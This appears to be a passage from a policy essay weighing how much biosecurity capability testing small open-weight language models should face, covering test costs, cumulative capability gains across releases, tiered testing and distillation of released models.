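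Cost is the strongest practical argument for limiting required tests. Sina Weibo's team trained VibeThinker for $7,800. Simulating a well-funded attacker, as OpenAI did, or recruiting 800 people, as Amazon did, would cost many times more than that. If regulators required either test for every release, only large companies could publish small models.

The case for more testing is that these arguments depend on assumptions that might not hold. The *Apertus 1.5* argument covers an attacker at home, but not a graduate with access to a laboratory. Weak recall matters less when the user can supply documents, and small models are improving quickly. Developers also can't take back a model after releasing it.

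Comparing each release only with existing open models can also miss gains that add up over many releases. Reflection rates a risk as "Limited" if Beam doesn't materially add to what comparable open models already allow. If each new model scores 3 points above the previous best and every developer judges that margin immaterial, open models will gain 30 points over ten releases without any developer reporting a material increase. Developers therefore also need a fixed standard, such as human experts' scores on the same test.

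The two cases are compatible if early results determine how much more testing is done. Any developer can afford the paired automated tests, and SecureBio gives developers access to BioTIER on request. The expensive tests could wait until a model clearly beats others of its size when using documents or tools, or comes close to experts on open-ended troubleshooting. A public institute could then run them, so a small team wouldn't have to pay for a trial.

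No rule will make hobbyists run these tests when they distil a model, so the developer of the starting model is probably the last party that will test it properly. Before release, that developer could distil a strong open teacher into the starting model, test the result with access to documents and tools, and treat that score as the starting model's real capability.
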